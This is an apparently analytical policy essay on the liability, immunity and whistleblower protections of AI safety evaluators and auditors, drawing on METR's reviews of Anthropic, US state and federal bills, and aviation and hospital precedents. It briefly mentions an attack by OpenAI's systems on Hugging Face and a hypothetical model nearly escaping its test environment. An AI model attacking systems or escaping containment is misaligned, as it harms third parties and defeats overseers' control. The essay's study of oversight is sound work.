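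Making developers pay regardless of fault would not solve the problem. Evidence that a developer knew of the danger would still increase the damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would hurt the company even more than it does now. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download or keep it on its own servers. If a criminal uses the downloaded version in a cyberattack, victims may never be able to show which model was responsible, whereas the developer's servers would have kept a log. A developer that wanted to avoid liability would therefore have a reason to publish the model, even though that is more dangerous. Under negligence law, it must at least weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless.

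Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Spending $50 million on safety instead of $10 million would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, an expected saving to society of $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected saving is $25 million, less than the extra $40 million it would spend. In the warning formula, M stops rising once the company is bankrupt. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to liability without fault partly because the extra spending might persuade a jury that the company was careful and so owes nothing.

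Ramakrishnan also gives reasons why lawsuits can reveal dangers. A claimant must investigate to prove carelessness, and the findings may damage the company's reputation more than the award does. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. A company's lawyer can also tell the chief executive that following the best testing practices will help in court.

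These effects probably differ between standard tests and new ones. If every major developer checks whether its models can help with cyberattacks, a company that skips the check will look careless, so liability encourages it. But a claimant can't easily blame a company for leaving out a test that nobody else has thought of, and running it can only add to the company's legal risk. Liability may therefore discourage new tests, which is a serious problem in a field where many of the dangers are new.

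Ramakrishnan concludes that any form of liability will have some discouraging effect and that the law should require developers to investigate. The argument about incentives is strong, but Ramakrishnan does not measure what AI companies have done. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is some evidence on the other side. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed a good deal of new information, some of it alarming, without being required to. This is a counterexample on disclosure if Anthropic did not leave out the worst, which Mowshowitz openly assumes. It is weaker evidence about testing, because outsiders cannot see which tests a company chose not to run.

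### How fear could change a dangerous-capability report

The most visible change would be more findings that a danger "cannot be ruled out". Anthropic already made such a finding in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do so. The decision can be explained without a legal motive, because adding safeguards is much less of a burden than withholding a model, so F is small and the threshold for acting should be low.

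The phrase "cannot rule out" does more harm when a report gives no estimate of the remaining chance. Suppose a model fails in all 30 attempts to break into practice networks. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail 30 times in a row about 4 per cent of the time, so the evaluator cannot confidently exclude a success rate of nearly 10 per cent. After 300 failures, the highest success rate the evaluator cannot confidently exclude falls to about 1 per cent. An evaluator that published these numbers would admit the same uncertainty as one that wrote "cannot rule out", but a developer could act on the numbers.

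Evaluators also have a legal reason to test less. Under the California decision on Underwriters Laboratories and asbestos, a tester is not liable for missing a hazard it never undertook to look for. An evaluator worried about lawsuits could agree to examine only cyberattacks that take less than an hour, and add two pages of caveats. Its report would be accurate but would not cover longer attacks.

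A narrow scope does not prove fear of liability, however. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It called the assessment preliminary and listed what it was based on. The limited time and information are an obvious practical reason for the narrow scope, and readers need to know about them.

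Fear of liability may keep some advice from being written down. A safety researcher who expects claimants' lawyers to read every message might phone a manager instead. The manager may still get the warning, but the next team cannot check the reasoning behind it or find out whether anyone acted on it. These conversations leave little trace, so nobody knows how common they are.

Editing is easier to observe, because METR describes the terms it worked under. Anthropic could review and edit the September summary after METR drafted it, and METR approved the final version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company but did not change its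 conclusions. Nothing suggests that lawyers asked for those changes. But an evaluator that knows a company can veto its work may soften its first draft, and comparing that draft with the final version would not reveal this.

Researchers can count forecasters' false alarms afterwards, but when an AI company skips a test, they have no result to examine. If evaluators and developers published their test plans before starting, readers could at least see which planned tests were missing from the final report.

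### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its November 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR, which had read both the public and private versions, suggested a more informative way to state how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In public, Anthropic reported a large speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

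METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the public sentence, though consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, gave readers a clear "no" when the company privately saw a close call. The gap is too small to show that Anthropic intended to mislead, especially as it thought its own estimate was probably too high.

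No source attributes the difference to fear of lawsuits, and the private text is some evidence against that explanation. A company trying mainly to avoid legal risk would be unlikely to write down its doubts and show them to an outside evaluator. Anthropic made itself easier to criticise by recording what it thought, as a volcano observatory does when it keeps a franker assessment in its files than the one it publishes.

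The redactions in METR's own assessment are much larger. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also called the details commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

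Here too, the stated motive is competition. That fits what is known about the evidence, which included training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. But a company would prefer to give this motive rather than a legal one, and outsiders cannot check it because they have not seen the removed passages. The sentences most useful to a claimant's lawyer stayed in, including the finding that models in use in July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is only slight evidence against a legal motive, because Anthropic's right to remove material covered non-public information and may not have extended to METR's conclusions.

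Fear of liability does not seem to have silenced METR's staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. That is blunter than the "plausible" in METR's review, but the review covered the models of mid-July, while Cotra drew on evidence up to October.

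Outside criticism can also improve a report without a lawsuit. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version, and readers could compare METR's original and updated reviews. A similar record of drafts, with the reason for each edit, would be the best way to find out whether lawyers or commercial rivals had more influence on the November redactions.

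## Which legal protections do AI evaluators and safety staff have now?

American AI statutes prohibit developers from punishing safety staff who report certain dangers. None of them gives an outside evaluator immunity if it misses a danger and an injured third party sues. Evaluators rely instead on contracts, insurance and older laws written for other purposes. European rules give them more protection against retaliation by a developer, but not against lawsuits by victims.

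### The 2026 audit laws

Three states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois required audits for the largest developers, California set rules for auditors, and Virginia ordered a study. No auditor has to comply with any of them before 2028.

| | Illinois: Safety Measures Act | California: AB 1405 | California: SB 813 | Virginia: study law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No | No |
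| Auditor's duties | Competence, independence, accepted auditing standards, a signed report | Much the same, plus a statement of limits and ten years of records | A yearly report to the state on methods and funding | None |
| Penalties | Fines on the developer | Removal of the auditor from the register | Loss of the state's designation | None |
| Confidentiality | The developer may restrict notes, copies and disclosure | Left to contract | The auditor may redact secrets from its yearly report | None |
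| Immunity for the auditor | None | None | None | None |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that have revenue above $500 million a year and build the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify it.

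A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it preserves all existing legal remedies, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the developer or the auditor.

The auditor may read the developer's unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid it to take notes or keep copies. This protects trade secrets, but if a victim sued in 2031 over a 2029 report, the auditor might lack the working papers it needed to defend itself by showing what it had checked. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep such records for ten years, so a firm that audited one developer under both laws would have to negotiate for the right to keep them.

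DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no Illinois body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep the report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. Under the Act, public-records requests do not cover any audit documents that the state receives. A journalist therefore could not get them that way, but a claimant could still demand the full report from the developer in a lawsuit.

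The Act sets no procedure for an auditor that finds an urgent danger. Members of the public may report a critical safety incident to the state, and an auditor presumably could too, but nothing in the Act overrides a confidentiality agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a clearer rule for federal law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators would have to keep confidential information secret but could generally publish anything else, including concerns about the developer's conduct.

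*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. A trial would give the developer and the auditor practice, but its findings could become evidence in a later lawsuit.

### California's register and Virginia's study

California's two laws took their final form on 9 September 2026. From 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, without registering. If a developer commissions a test for its own purposes of whether a model can help build a weapon, that test probably falls outside the definition. If so, much of METR and Apollo Research's current work would not require registration.

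A registered auditor must follow recognised industry standards where they exist. Its report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. Describing these limits also protects the auditor, because California's courts have refused to hold a tester liable for a hazard it never undertook to look for.

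The committee's analysis quotes four industry groups that wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for negligence and other failings. The final law's consequences are mild. The state can remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer it to the attorney general. The law also forbids auditors to punish employees who report the firm for breaking the registration rules. That provision would not protect an employee who reported a dangerous model that the firm had audited properly.

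SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations. Hiring one is voluntary, but early drafts would have rewarded developers that did, at first with a complete defence to injury claims and later with a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the version that passed, an audit under a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using AI (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

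That sentence helps a developer, which can show the audit to a jury, but it does not obviously help the auditor, which neither developed nor used the model. Under the same law, missing a standard does not by itself create liability, though a claimant could still cite it as evidence of carelessness.

Virginia's law only calls for a study of whether licensing verification organisations is feasible, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). It creates no duties or protections. The original bill, described in VPAP's *SB384* (2026), would have licensed these organisations. The study's report was due by 1 November 2026 and does not appear to have been published.

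### How an audit law can create a duty

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a filter that stops its model from helping with cyberattacks. In March 2029 an Illinois auditor certifies that the developer has followed its framework, but doesn't check the filter, which is off. In May an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies.

The Illinois Act would help the patient's family prove that the auditor owed a duty and breached it. Illinois courts already treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and the Act requires auditors to follow accepted standards. The Act also supports the argument that the audit was meant to protect the public and not just the developer. Without it, the family would have to establish both the duty and the breach from the general case law on testers.

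The auditor would have some good defenses. Like California's SB 53, the Act is about mass catastrophes, so the legislature may not have meant it to protect a single patient. The Act also gives the auditor no power to stop a release. A developer could receive a damning report, publish it within the 30 days allowed and keep selling the model. The family would therefore have to show that this developer would have acted on such a report, though that should be fairly easy when the remedy was to switch on a filter.

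An auditor that followed accepted standards would have a strong defence, but frontier AI has few such standards yet. Accounting firms may be better protected than other auditors, because a separate Illinois statute bars most negligence claims by non-clients against licensed accountants. No court has decided whether an AI safety audit counts as accountancy.

### Whistleblower law for employees

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them from the developer that employs them if they report that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to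 investigate, but not reports to a newspaper.

The protection is strong in court. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee who has lost their job must show only that their report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them even without the report. A judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter.

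The main weakness of SB 53's protections is the threshold for catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that an employee can rarely calculate the likely death toll from a new kind of danger. An employee can use the internal channel in good faith but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause", so someone could lose their job over a sincere but poorly supported report. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can sue for more.

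Even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, it would not have protected an OpenAI investigator who called the Canadian police about Jesse Van Rootselaar against a manager's wishes. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a lone gunman, and the RCMP is not among the authorities the law lists. California's general whistleblower law would not clearly have applied either, because it covers reports that an employer has broken the law. An investigator fired for the call would have had to argue that the dismissal violated public policy, a less certain claim that rests on case law.

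Illinois will give covered employees much the same protection from January 2027. DLA Piper notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower law partly fills that gap, because it protects workers who report a danger to public health even when nobody has broken a law.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations, and it covers contractors only if a court treats them as employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court might do so for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. These limits matter because developers often hire outsiders to attack their models to find weaknesses. New York's general law covers individual contractors unless they are themselves employers, so a freelance tester might qualify but METR would not.

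Some older federal laws apply to outside evaluators. A 2016 statute protects individuals from trade secret liability when they report a suspected violation of law to a government official in confidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it. An embedded evaluator who thought a share offering misdescribed a model's dangers could therefore report this to the Commission.

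These rules apply only to suspected violations of law. A model can be extremely dangerous even if its developer has broken no law, and an evaluator that disclosed confidential findings about such a model would have only its contract to rely on. Neither rule requires the developer to renew the evaluator's access.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do little to change this for evaluation organisations, because it prohibits discrimination in employment. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation for reporting an AI security flaw or safety failure could get the job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025). The bill has sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups have endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and was still there in June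 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### European protection against retaliation

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, the self-employed, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of AI Act violations, so an evaluator's staff can qualify for protection if they learned of the violation through their work.

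The Directive prohibits retaliation, including cancelling a contract early and blacklisting someone across an industry. It also protects organisations connected to the whistleblower through work, which could include the evaluation organisation. Whistleblowers are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a violation. They may go public if there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or if the authorities have failed to act in time.

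But the Directive protects only reports of violations, and not every danger is a violation. It also operates through the national laws of EU countries, so an American evaluator working in San Francisco would struggle to use it against an American developer.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to give other evaluators free access for research after release. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results.

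The promise applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors set a less clear limit, because they include an open-ended right to request a delay.

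Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and the developers made their promises to the European Commission, not to evaluators. An evaluator that lost its access could complain to the Commission's AI Office but probably could not sue to enforce the code. The code also does not limit claims by people whom a model has injured.

### Caps, indemnities and disclaimers

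Contracts mostly move costs between the evaluator and the developer. Suppose an evaluator charges $400,000 for a test, and the contract caps its liability at that fee. The evaluator misses a danger, a patient dies, and the family wins $10 million from the evaluator. The cap does not reduce the award, because the family never agreed to the contract. If the developer also sues the evaluator for $30 million in lost business, it can recover at most $400,000.

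An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the developer had given the evaluator one and could still pay, it would have to reimburse the evaluator for the $10 million. A good indemnity also pays for lawyers from the start, which matters to a small nonprofit, even one that would eventually win the case.

Indemnities can also protect the developer. OpenAI's ordinary terms of use have required business users to cover OpenAI's losses from claims connected with their use of its service. An evaluator that tests a model through a standard account may therefore have agreed to cover the developer's losses if the testing leads to a claim.

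Auditors may not be able to get an indemnity for compulsory audits. American securities regulators do not consider an accountant independent if the client has agreed to cover the accountant's liability for negligence. If Illinois applied the same principle to AI auditors, they would lose their best contractual protection just as the new law made it easier to bring claims against them. The principle is sound, since an auditor who is indemnified for negligence has less reason to be careful, but small evaluators might refuse the work without an indemnity.

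A disclaimer rarely binds a stranger who suffers a physical injury, so an accurate statement of what the evaluator tested protects it better.

A 1997 federal law protects unpaid volunteers at American nonprofits from most claims of ordinary negligence, including claims by people who have no agreement with the nonprofit. It does not protect paid staff or the nonprofit itself, so it would help a nonprofit evaluator's unpaid board members much more than its researchers.

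### Insurance and its AI exclusions

Professional insurance helps an evaluator pay claims and usually covers its legal defence, but it does not limit the victim's rights. Most policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. An evaluator that stopped buying insurance in 2028 could therefore have no cover for a 2030 lawsuit over a 2027 report, even if it was insured when it wrote the report.

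An evaluator whose careless report contributed to a patient's death might also be uninsured against the claim, even with both professional and general liability policies. Professional policies for technology firms often exclude bodily injury, because insurers expect a general liability policy to cover it. But general liability policies often exclude professional services, such as testing and advice.

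Insurers have recently made this worse by drafting exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' policies, covering claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. That exclusion would remove part of most firms' cover, but it could remove nearly all the cover of an organisation that only tests AI models.

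Some insurers now sell policies for AI failures, mainly to companies that build or use AI. An evaluator could negotiate similar cover, but insurers have almost no past claims to base a price on. Neither Illinois nor California requires AI auditors to carry insurance, so a family that wins its case against a small auditor could collect very little.

### Risks and protections compared

| Risk | Existing protection | What remains uncovered |
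|---|---|---|
| A victim sues an outside evaluator over a missed danger | A narrow stated scope, an indemnity, insurance | No immunity, and insurance may exclude AI or bodily injury |
| A victim sues a compulsory auditor | Proof that it followed accepted standards | No immunity, few standards, and possibly no indemnity or working papers |
| The developer sues over careless work | A liability cap | Deliberate wrongdoing |
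| The developer sues over a published alarm | Defamation rules, anti-SLAPP statutes, the EU code | Breaches of confidentiality, and developers that have not signed the code |
| The developer ends an evaluator's access | The EU code and Directive, where they apply | No specific protection in American law |
| An outsider gives an American authority confidential findings | The 2016 trade secrets statute and the securities rule | Dangers that involve no suspected violation |
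| A developer dismisses safety staff for a report | SB 53, and the Illinois Act from 2027 | Most dangers below the catastrophic threshold, and reports to the press |
| A victim sues a safety employee personally | The employer usually pays | No immunity, and no money if the employer is bankrupt |

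## Should AI evaluators be immune from lawsuits?

A bill in Congress would stop victims of an AI catastrophe from suing the licensed evaluator that had assessed the model, except for deliberate wrongdoing. AI researchers have asked for a promise that developers will not sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Legislators have also proposed protecting developers whose models pass an audit, but this would not protect the evaluator and could leave it as the only party a victim can sue.

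The promise to testers is easy to justify because it doesn't prevent any victim from suing. It is harder to justify immunity for an evaluator's conclusions, since someone has to bear the loss when those conclusions are careless.

### The immunity proposed in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that would have required large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to audit and assess them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) describes these verifiers as immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited. The draft itself gave them immunity only for losses from a "catastrophic risk" that materialized.

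The sponsors, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, reworked the draft and introduced it as a new bill on 23 July. The new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the immunity almost unchanged. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act, like the AI whistleblower bill, will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

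Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies meet those thresholds. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. Nobody has a settled method for that comparison, which is a good reason to give verifiers some protection from lawsuits that judge them in hindsight.

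The protection is very strong, though. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and only for "willful misconduct", a term the bill borrows from a 2005 law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness is not enough, because all three conditions must be met. The June draft also copied the vaccine law's requirement that claimants describe misconduct relating to the "covered countermeasure" given to the victim, but the July bill drops it.

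Suppose a verifier's lead assessor suspects that a developer's safeguards don't work, but signs the report anyway to meet a deadline. An attack then kills 200 people. The assessor was reckless but probably had no wrongful purpose, so the victims' families would lose if they sued.

A family would struggle to win even if the verifier had taken a bribe. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand any documents until the court had dealt with the verifier's request to dismiss the case. They would therefore have to oppose that request without the emails that would prove the bribe. A verifier that had complied with its legal obligations and the government's guidelines could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

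The vaccine law also set up a fund to compensate people seriously injured by a covered medicine. The FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers adopts that law's immunity but not its fund.

The government would still have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it broke its obligations, or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The last ground would not apply if the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This exception is sensible because it rewards unwelcome warnings. The bill also forbids verifiers to knowingly misrepresent anything in a report, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. A verifier that lied would lose its licence, and federal prosecutors could perhaps charge it under the general law against false statements to the government.

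### Who and what the bill leaves exposed

The immunity applies only to catastrophes, and the bill sets much the same threshold as California's SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A verifier would be immune if its careless report contributed to 51 deaths, but not if it contributed to a single death. One reason to limit immunity this way is that only the larger disaster could produce claims that no evaluator could pay. But a single $10 million award would also bankrupt most nonprofits, and smaller incidents are much more likely.

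The bill would give many evaluators no immunity. It separately requires a wider group of developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't protect those auditors. Perhaps the sponsors thought auditors needed immunity less because a written framework gives them something definite to check against. An evaluator working voluntarily for a developer, as METR and Apollo Research do now, would also be unprotected unless it had a licence and was acting as the developer's verifier.

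A verifier could hire a specialist firm to run its cyberattack tests. The bill would make that firm "stand in the place of" the verifier for every obligation, but it does not clearly extend the verifier's immunity to the firm. A claimant who could not sue the verifier would have a reason to sue the firm instead.

The bill also limits verifiers' immunity to claims over missed alarms. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. If the alarm proved false and the developer sued the verifier over, say, $3 billion in lost sales, the immunity would not apply, because no catastrophe had happened.

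This discourages warnings. In the earlier warning formula, removing lawsuits over missed alarms but keeping those over false ones raised the threshold for a warning from about 13 to 25 per cent. The effect may be small, because a court would probably hesitate to award damages over a report that the law required. Congress could remove it by extending the immunity to good-faith referrals.

The immunity has attracted little public discussion. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) omits it from its account of the verification section. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" without mentioning immunity. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described the June draft as raising the leading state laws on transparency and auditing to national standards,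 but neither Illinois nor California gives its auditors immunity.

### A safe harbor for testing

Evaluators who do not work under contract worry instead that the developer will sue them or close their accounts for testing its models. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed their disclosure rules, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it.

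The second promise is hard to keep because a criminal looking for bomb instructions and a researcher checking whether a model gives them may type the same words. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Under either arrangement, the company being examined would no longer decide alone who counts as a researcher.

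Software security offers a precedent. Many companies promise not to sue people who find and privately report a flaw, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is less clear whether these protections cover testing a chatbot for dangerous advice, because the tester doesn't break into anything.

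Some AI companies have adopted part of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though its scope was ambiguous. They also reported that Cohere allowed adversarial testing without making an explicit legal promise. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also made the conditional promise in the EU's code of practice. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Any company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith tests of its own systems as authorised.

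A developer's promise not to sue binds only the developer. A stranger can still sue the researcher if a test damages the stranger's computers, and a victim can still sue if the researcher wrongly declares the model safe. The proposal deserves support because the developer gives up claims it would seldom win, while everyone else keeps their rights. Congress could go further and bar developers' claims by statute, which would help researchers who evaluate models from companies that refuse to make the promise.

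### Immunity for the developer

Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes proposals that would give AI companies some immunity if they prove they follow safety standards. California's SB 813 was one of these until the legislature removed the protection. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill that would protect developers when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their product and makes a mistake. The developer would have to publish documents on the model's design and limits, and would remain liable for recklessness.

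Supporters of legal immunity for certified developers want to give companies a reason to submit to outside checks that no law requires, but the reward may be too large. If a certificate protects a developer from billions of dollars of claims, the developer has a much stronger reason to choose a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator has more to lose by refusing to certify. A mistaken pass would also do more harm, because victims would lose their claim against the company that built the model.

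The evaluator could also end up worse off. Suppose a disaster causes $500 million in losses. The developer could pay but is immune, so the victims sue an evaluator with $5 million in assets. If legislators also made the evaluator immune, the victims would recover nothing from either.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this combination. It would replace state laws on the same subjects as its own rules, such as auditing, but Trahan's office notes that it preserves laws of general application. Families could still sue the developer for ordinary negligence. Immunity for the verifier is much easier to defend when they can, and legislators should not give both parties immunity.

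### Aviation: reports, facts and confessions

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and publishes what it thinks caused them. Federal law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages from the crash. The Board's regulations apply this ban to reports containing its conclusions, but let courts use its investigators' factual reports. An investigator may testify about the position of a switch in the wreckage, but may not give an opinion on whether the pilot caused the crash. Families who sue have to hire their own experts to argue what caused it.

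The rule keeps the investigation from becoming preparation for the trial, and it lets companies help the Board without fearing that its conclusions will decide their liability. The same rule would suit investigations of AI accidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face.

A rule barring crash reports from court would suit evaluations done before an accident much less well. A crash report gives an opinion about past events, while a dangerous-capability report is part of the events, because the developer may have read it and released the model anyway. Barring that report would exclude the best proof that the developer knew of the danger. Evaluators should want it admitted, since it also shows that they gave the warning.

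A second aviation scheme protects people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks before and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. They trust NASA partly because it has no power to punish them. If the aviation regulator learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided the pilot reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately and had no recent violations. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and injured passengers can still sue.

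A reporting system for AI, like the one for pilots, could collect near-misses from lab safety teams, such as a model that nearly escaped its test environment. The main obstacle is that the industry is small. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a pilot's name from a report is enough to hide who wrote it. If only five companies train the largest models, a report about an unusual training run may identify its author even without a name. The body receiving the reports might have to publish only combined findings, or wait a year before publishing.

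### Hospitals: privileged analysis

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses the fear that claimants will use a hospital's honest study of a mistake against it. If the hospital sends its analysis to a registered patient safety organisation, the analysis is generally privileged, so claimants cannot obtain it or use it in court. There is a narrow exception for evidence of a crime.

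The original records stay available. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose, the family can get the medical chart and question the nurse, but they can't get the committee's later discussion of why the dose was wrong. The hospital can't hide the chart by sending a copy to the organisation. Documents that fall in between have been disputed. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

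This is the most useful model for lab safety teams. The law could protect a team's voluntary study of a failure while still letting claimants obtain the test logs, risk reports and records of who decided what. That would reduce the developer's legal incentive not to look for new dangers, which Ramakrishnan identified as a drawback of tort liability. It would not have protected a recommendation to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because that would have been an ordinary business decision and not a later study of a mistake.

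But the privilege would weaken claims in which only the developer has the expertise to explain what went wrong. A family can hire a doctor to interpret a medical chart, whereas there may be nobody outside the company who can interpret the logs of an unreleased model. A privilege for AI should therefore probably come with a duty to give claimants the underlying data in a usable form.

### Just culture in Italian civil protection

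Just culture also comes from aviation. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines it as a culture that does not punish people for decisions consistent with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Italian researchers and lawyers, including those who worked on the CIMA Research Foundation's project on disaster prosecutions, want to apply the same approach to civil protection.

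Under a rule based on gross negligence, prosecutors would not charge the Vibo Valentia official whose computer models missed the storm, but they could still charge an official who saw the forecast and went home. Bernardo De Bernardinis would be a harder case, because he reassured L'Aquila about the tremors before he had heard from the seismologists. One could call that recklessness or a clumsy attempt to calm people down. His liability would depend on which description is right, and the rule would not settle that.

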